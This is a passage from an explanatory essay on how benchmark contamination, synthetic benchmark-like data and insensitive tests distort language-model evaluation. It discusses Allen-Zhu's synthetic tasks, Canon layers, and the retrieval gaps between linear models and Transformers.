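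To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples. In one version of the data, 500 examples were reworded versions of questions from half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form. Compared with training on data without these questions, this raised scores by 13 to 17 points on that half and by 10 to 11 points on the other half. Most of the gain therefore came from practice with that type of puzzle rather than from having seen particular questions.

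There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched, so they borrowed the rate of four duplicates per question from MBPP. Part of Olmo's gain came from the clean version getting worse during training. On a third benchmark, ZebraLogic, reworded duplicates barely helped and sometimes hurt. The researchers themselves warn against reading their work as "debunking" language models.

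Training data can inflate a score without containing any version of the test questions. In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues reported that synthetic data resembling a benchmark can raise the score as much as training on the test set. They measured the inflation against a held-out set of comparable questions. They also rewrote GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. Models trained on the benchmark-like data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, and the researchers found similar patterns in an audit of 46 open-weight models.

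Part 2.1 describes a slightly different failure. A model that had memorised templates should do well on Factory-GSM, because the templates are unchanged, so the shortcut apparently depends on surface features of the problems. The result also suggests that training on iGSM problems rewritten to look more like GSM8K could raise a model's GSM8K score more than it improves the model's ability.

These experiments therefore partly support the French GPQA example. Filters miss reworded questions, and training on reworded questions can raise scores. But none of the experiments used translations, and the gains on MuSR came mostly from practice with the type of question, whereas Allen-Zhu has in mind a model that learns the answers. That is perhaps more likely on GPQA, where many questions depend on specialist knowledge.

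### Problems that nobody had solved

There is another way to exclude leaked answers, which is to give the model problems that nobody has solved.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

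The model can't have remembered answers that nobody had found. Some of the 372 "open" problems may turn out to have been solved in forgotten papers, but probably not most of them. The model may well have remembered the techniques and applied them where nobody had tried them. That would still be reasoning by the standard of Part 2.1, where the model also combines familiar operations in an order it hasn't seen. Remembered problems can no longer plausibly explain all of the mathematical ability of a model this strong, whatever its training data contained.

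OpenAI has kept the model behind the 722 manuscripts closed, so outsiders can't tell how much of its success is due to its size, its architecture, or the mathematics it trained on, or why it made no progress on the other 3,600 or so problems. But with iGSM, the experimenters could show that the 4-layer model failed because it was too shallow, since a deeper model of half the size succeeded on the same data. Unsolved problems are also useless for testing weaker models, which would solve none of them. A small open model with a high GSM8K score could still owe much of it to contamination.

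Olympiad results are similarly hard to interpret. Vatter reports in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and failed the hardest one, as did almost every human contestant. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for the models' success, because the contest uses new problems every year. Allen-Zhu's example of a model that solves olympiad geometry by Wu's method and brute force doesn't fully apply here, because Wu's method can't solve the number theory or combinatorics problems. But he is right that the marks alone don't show which method a model used. The written proofs give more evidence, since a proof by Wu's method would consist largely of polynomial algebra, though a proof need not show how the solver found it.

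The failure on the hardest problem is also slight evidence against brute force, since a brute-force solver would have no particular reason to struggle most with the problem people find hardest. A perfect score would not have provided this evidence.

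## Comparing architectures: what standard scores miss

Leaked questions are a minor problem when researchers compare network designs, or architectures, by training several models on the same text. Allen-Zhu instead objects that the usual tests are too insensitive, so two architectures can get the same score even though one is much worse at something basic.

Allen-Zhu mainly compares Transformers with linear models. A linear model has a fixed-size memory, so the computation per token stays constant, whereas a Transformer's grows with the length of the text. If linear models are as good as their benchmark scores suggest, they are the obvious choice for long documents.

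### Gains smaller than the noise

Academic researchers often compare architectures by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu argues that this scale is too small to rank them. He trained one Transformer with eight random seeds, and its score varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Different architectures typically scored within 1 or 2 points of each other, so a new design's 2-point gain may just be due to a lucky seed. The scores still varied substantially when he fixed the order of the training data and changed only the initial parameters.

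More runs would help with this. If the best and worst of eight runs differ by 4 points, the standard deviation is about 1.4 points, and about eight runs of each design would be enough to detect a true 2-point gain most of the time.

More runs don't help when every model is guessing. Allen-Zhu gave his models the birth years of three people, told them which new person was born in the same year as each, and asked when one of the new people was born. Guessing among the three years gets 33.3%, and the models scored between 30% and 36%. Such a test can't show whether one design is better than another at longer chains of reasoning.

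Comparing training loss instead doesn't help, because a model that memorises quickly can reach a low loss early. Allen-Zhu's example is the linear model Mamba.

### Following a chain of links

Allen-Zhu's alternative is to train much smaller models, mostly with around 100 million parameters or fewer, on five artificial tasks:

- **Depo** (reasoning depth): follow a chain of links.
- **Brevo** (reasoning breadth): list everything that an item depends on, in a valid order.
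- **Capo** (knowledge capacity): store facts about invented people, which he measures in bits per parameter.
- **Mano** (knowledge manipulation): do arithmetic modulo 23 without writing out steps.
- **Lano** (language structure): write strings that obey an artificial grammar.

In Depo, the model reads a shuffled list of pairs, each linking an item to its successor. In a tiny example, the list is B→E, C→A, A→D, E→C, D→B, and the model might have to give the third successor of A. The chain is A→D→B→E, so the model must immediately answer E. The real problems have up to 375 items and chains of up to 8 links, or up to 125 items with longer names and chains of up to 16 links.

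Depo shows far larger differences between architectures than web text does. Allen-Zhu trained a 12-layer Transformer on chains of up to 8 links, and it got almost no 4-link questions right. With an addition he calls Canon layers, it got more than half of the 8-link questions right.

A Canon layer updates each token's internal state by adding a weighted sum of the states of that token and the three before it: h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃, where each w holds one learned weight per coordinate. This connects neighbouring tokens directly and with little computation. Without it, a Transformer has to connect them through attention, which searches the whole text.

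In some runs, Canon layers made no difference on 1-link questions but a large difference on longer chains. Allen-Zhu infers that the layers help a model build each longer chain on the shorter ones already learned. He thinks an ordinary Transformer could do about as well with unlimited training, so Depo measures how quickly a design learns a skill from plentiful examples.

Linear models did worse than Transformers on Depo, even with Canon layers. They could follow chains of about 4 links, while Transformers could follow 8 or 16. They had enough memory. The pairs in one of the harder problems amount to less than 1,700 bits, and the linear model Mamba2 can hold about 1.2 million numbers in memory. Allen-Zhu found that linear models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two links, and he argues that such errors compound along the chain.

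### Sixty-four larger models

For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu checked these findings on real text by training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens from the web. He had published the recipes and results by December 2025, almost a year before the paper came out. Each run at the largest size cost about $100,000. He trained every design at its two or three best learning rates, which set how much the parameters change at each step, but didn't repeat runs with different seeds.

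The runs included eight pairs of Transformers that differed only in whether they had the Canon recipe. The Canon model had the higher average score on 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense in all eight pairs. At 8 billion parameters, the average rose from 66.9 to 67.7 and the MMLU score from 60.6 to 62.4. These gains are small, but if the recipe made no difference, the chance of the Canon model winning all eight would be 1 in 256. The pairs aren't fully independent, though, because they shared a seed and the same text. The recipe also reduces the Transformer's usual encoding of word positions, so the gain isn't necessarily due to the Canon layers alone.

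A final score also depends on when training stops, because MMLU scores moved by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints of the same run. Allen-Zhu therefore compared whole training curves. The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens, which he rounds to 30%. The saving in training time is a little smaller, because each step takes 2% to 3% longer with Canon layers when the code is optimised. In his first version, each step took about 13% longer.

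### A birth year among 2,000 tokens

At 8 billion parameters, all with Canon layers, the models had these averages on the 13 tests:

| Model | Type | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDN2 (Allen-Zhu's version of Gated DeltaNet) | Linear | 68.2 |
| GLA5 (his version of gated linear attention) | Linear | 68.0 |
| LlamaCanon | Transformer | 67.7 |
| Mamba2 | Linear | 67.2 |

Someone choosing by these numbers would pick a linear model. Allen-Zhu then gave the same models a much simpler test. The prompt contains five sentences such as "[Name] was born in the year of 1987", mixed into unrelated Wikipedia text, and the model must then give one person's birth year. The test requires no outside knowledge, and guessing at random among the five years gives 20% accuracy.

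Without the Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99%. With it, the linear models fell behind, as these results for the 8-billion-parameter models show:

| Unrelated tokens | Best linear model | Transformers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 98.2% | at least 99.5% |
| 2,000 | 68.2% | above 97% |
| 4,000 | 50.2% | 94.6% (LlamaCanon) |

If the best linear model picks one of the five years at random whenever it can't recall the answer, a score of 68.2% means that it recalls about 60% of the answers. Two thousand tokens is only about three pages, well within the length of text that all the models trained on.

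The 13 standard tests barely measure this skill, because they mostly test knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Even the needle-in-a-haystack test, a common test of this skill, fails to reveal the weakness. The model has to find one odd sentence, such as "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: 7392041," in a long text. With 500 tokens of text, all the models scored above 99%, and two of the 8-billion-parameter linear models scored 100% on one version with 8,000 tokens.

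Allen-Zhu's explanation is that the odd sentence stands out. A linear model has to select what to keep in memory before it processes the question, and an abrupt sentence about magic numbers is a more obvious thing to keep than a birth year in the middle of encyclopedia text. This is plausible, but his test also differs by including five similar facts that a model can confuse. A test with a single birth year, or with five magic numbers, would help show how much each difference matters.

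The question in his test is always about the first of the five people, whose birth year is usually furthest from the end. This may make linear models look somewhat worse than they would if the person were chosen at random. But distance alone can't explain the result, because these models found the magic number across 8,000 tokens.

Some existing benchmarks show the weakness. On Just Read Twice, a set of 12 reading and retrieval scores, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Transformer got 64.7 and the best linear model 62.1. On BabiLong, which hides short stories in irrelevant text, LlamaCanon got 55.3 and the best linear model 44.8. Allen-Zhu thinks his own test isolates the weakness better, because both benchmarks also require reading comprehension or reasoning. Still, reporting them with the 13 standard tests would have given a researcher reason to doubt that the designs were equal.

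### The two-hop question again

Allen-Zhu also repeated the two-hop question. He expected 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens to be more than enough, but only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers clearly beat the 33.3% chance rate. They scored about 50%, which corresponds to solving about a quarter of the questions and guessing the rest. All the other models stayed within 5 points of chance, even though the whole prompt is only about 100 tokens long. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the Transformers' advantage.

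Misunderstanding the format probably doesn't explain the result, even though the models had no worked examples. They answered the one-hop question, which ends in the same words, almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu got similar results with other wordings and other kinds of facts.

It would be a mistake to conclude that deployed systems can't answer such questions. These are base models, and they had at most ten tokens for their answer, which leaves no room for a chain of thought. A model that first wrote down whose birth year it needed would turn the problem into two one-hop questions. Many large open models also combine attention with linear layers, partly to get reliable retrieval. (Allen-Zhu trained some hybrids of this kind, and they didn't become reliable at two-hop questions either, but he hasn't published those runs.)

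### Are synthetic tasks the better test?

Allen-Zhu thinks cheap training runs on real data are poor at telling architectures apart. Training on 100 billion tokens of web text showed no clear benefit from Canon layers in Transformers. The benefit became clear with ten times as many tokens, but small models trained on synthetic data had already shown it at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. The larger runs also used better web text, some of it rewritten by a language model, and he says he can't tell whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference. If it was the text, researchers may be able to compare architectures cheaply on real data.

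Results from the small models correctly predicted the direction of most effects. Among linear models, Canon layers helped gated linear attention most and Mamba2 least, as they had in the synthetic tasks. With Canon layers, gated linear attention also matched the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet.

Architectural changes that let models follow chains two to four times as long on Depo raised scores on the 13 tests by only 0.8 to 1.5 points, perhaps because those tests require little multi-step reasoning. Allen-Zhu also wrote in Part 4.1 that adding Canon layers never hurts linear models, but when he added them to the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2, its MMLU score fell from 45.4 to 43.1. He calls this a genuine regression.

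The larger runs also couldn't confirm the synthetic result that Transformers learn long chains much faster than linear models. Nearly all the models did no better than guessing on two-hop questions, so there was no gap to measure. The largest Transformers scored 50%, which is in the predicted direction, but Allen-Zhu considers that score too fragile to count as evidence.

The synthetic tasks are most useful where real pretraining shows no difference between architectures, but in those cases real pretraining can't be used to check them. Allen-Zhu reads the two-hop result as real pretraining failing to reveal differences that exist. One could equally say that the differences don't matter for models trained on this kind of text, and would matter only if developers added many more reasoning examples. He recommends that they do so from an early stage, which would also be a good test of his prediction.

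Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gain on MMLU, since both models in each pair were trained on the same text. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge and problem solving, so a higher score doesn't show that Canon layers improved reasoning depth, where the synthetic tasks showed the largest gains.

Some of the confirmed findings weren't strictly predictions. Allen-Zhu published the result on Canon layers in Transformers in May 2025, before he released the larger models, but he added the synthetic experiments on Gated DeltaNet in a later version of Part 4.1. He also acknowledges that earlier studies had found that models with a fixed-size memory are poor at copying text and looking up phone numbers.

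Results on synthetic tasks also depend on which tasks the researcher chooses. With Canon layers, linear models store about 40% more facts per parameter than Transformers on Capo but do much worse on Depo, so the better design depends on which skill one needs. Allen-Zhu chose not to test models on longer texts than they had trained on, because he considers the results too unstable. That makes sense for a clean comparison, but it leaves out an ability that matters for long documents. Synthetic tasks can also be noisy. On Mano, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones even when he took the best of eight runs.

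Other researchers have found similar benefits from mixing neighbouring tokens. *On the Power of Convolution-Augmented Transformer* adds short filters inside attention, one of the four places where Allen-Zhu puts Canon layers. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* reports that filters that vary with the input improve performance on difficult recall tasks. Two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B, also include short filters. This work supports the general idea but doesn't replicate the 30% saving or test whether synthetic tasks predict the results of large training runs. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments* tests Canon layers directly, but on models with only 4 million parameters.

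Outsiders can check the retrieval result more easily because the program that generates the birth-year questions is public and works on any model. They would have to retrain Allen-Zhu's own linear models to check the result on those, however, because Meta cleared only the Transformers' parameters for release.

### Right once or right every time

High scores can hide weaknesses in finished products too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

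Much of that drop comes from compounding errors. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. Small differences in retrieval matter for the same reason. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the weakest 8-billion-parameter linear model recalled about 95% of birth years, compared with at least 99.5% for the Transformers. At those rates, on a task that requires ten such facts, the linear model would get all ten right about 60% of the time and the Transformers about 95%.

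*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures something similar by comparing how often a model answers every variation of a question correctly with how often it answers at least one correctly. Researchers can therefore use a benchmark to detect unreliability without training a model from scratch, as long as the benchmark requires correct answers to more than one variation of a question.

Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. This selects for weaknesses, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but the exam can't show whether the models' architecture or their training data caused these errors.
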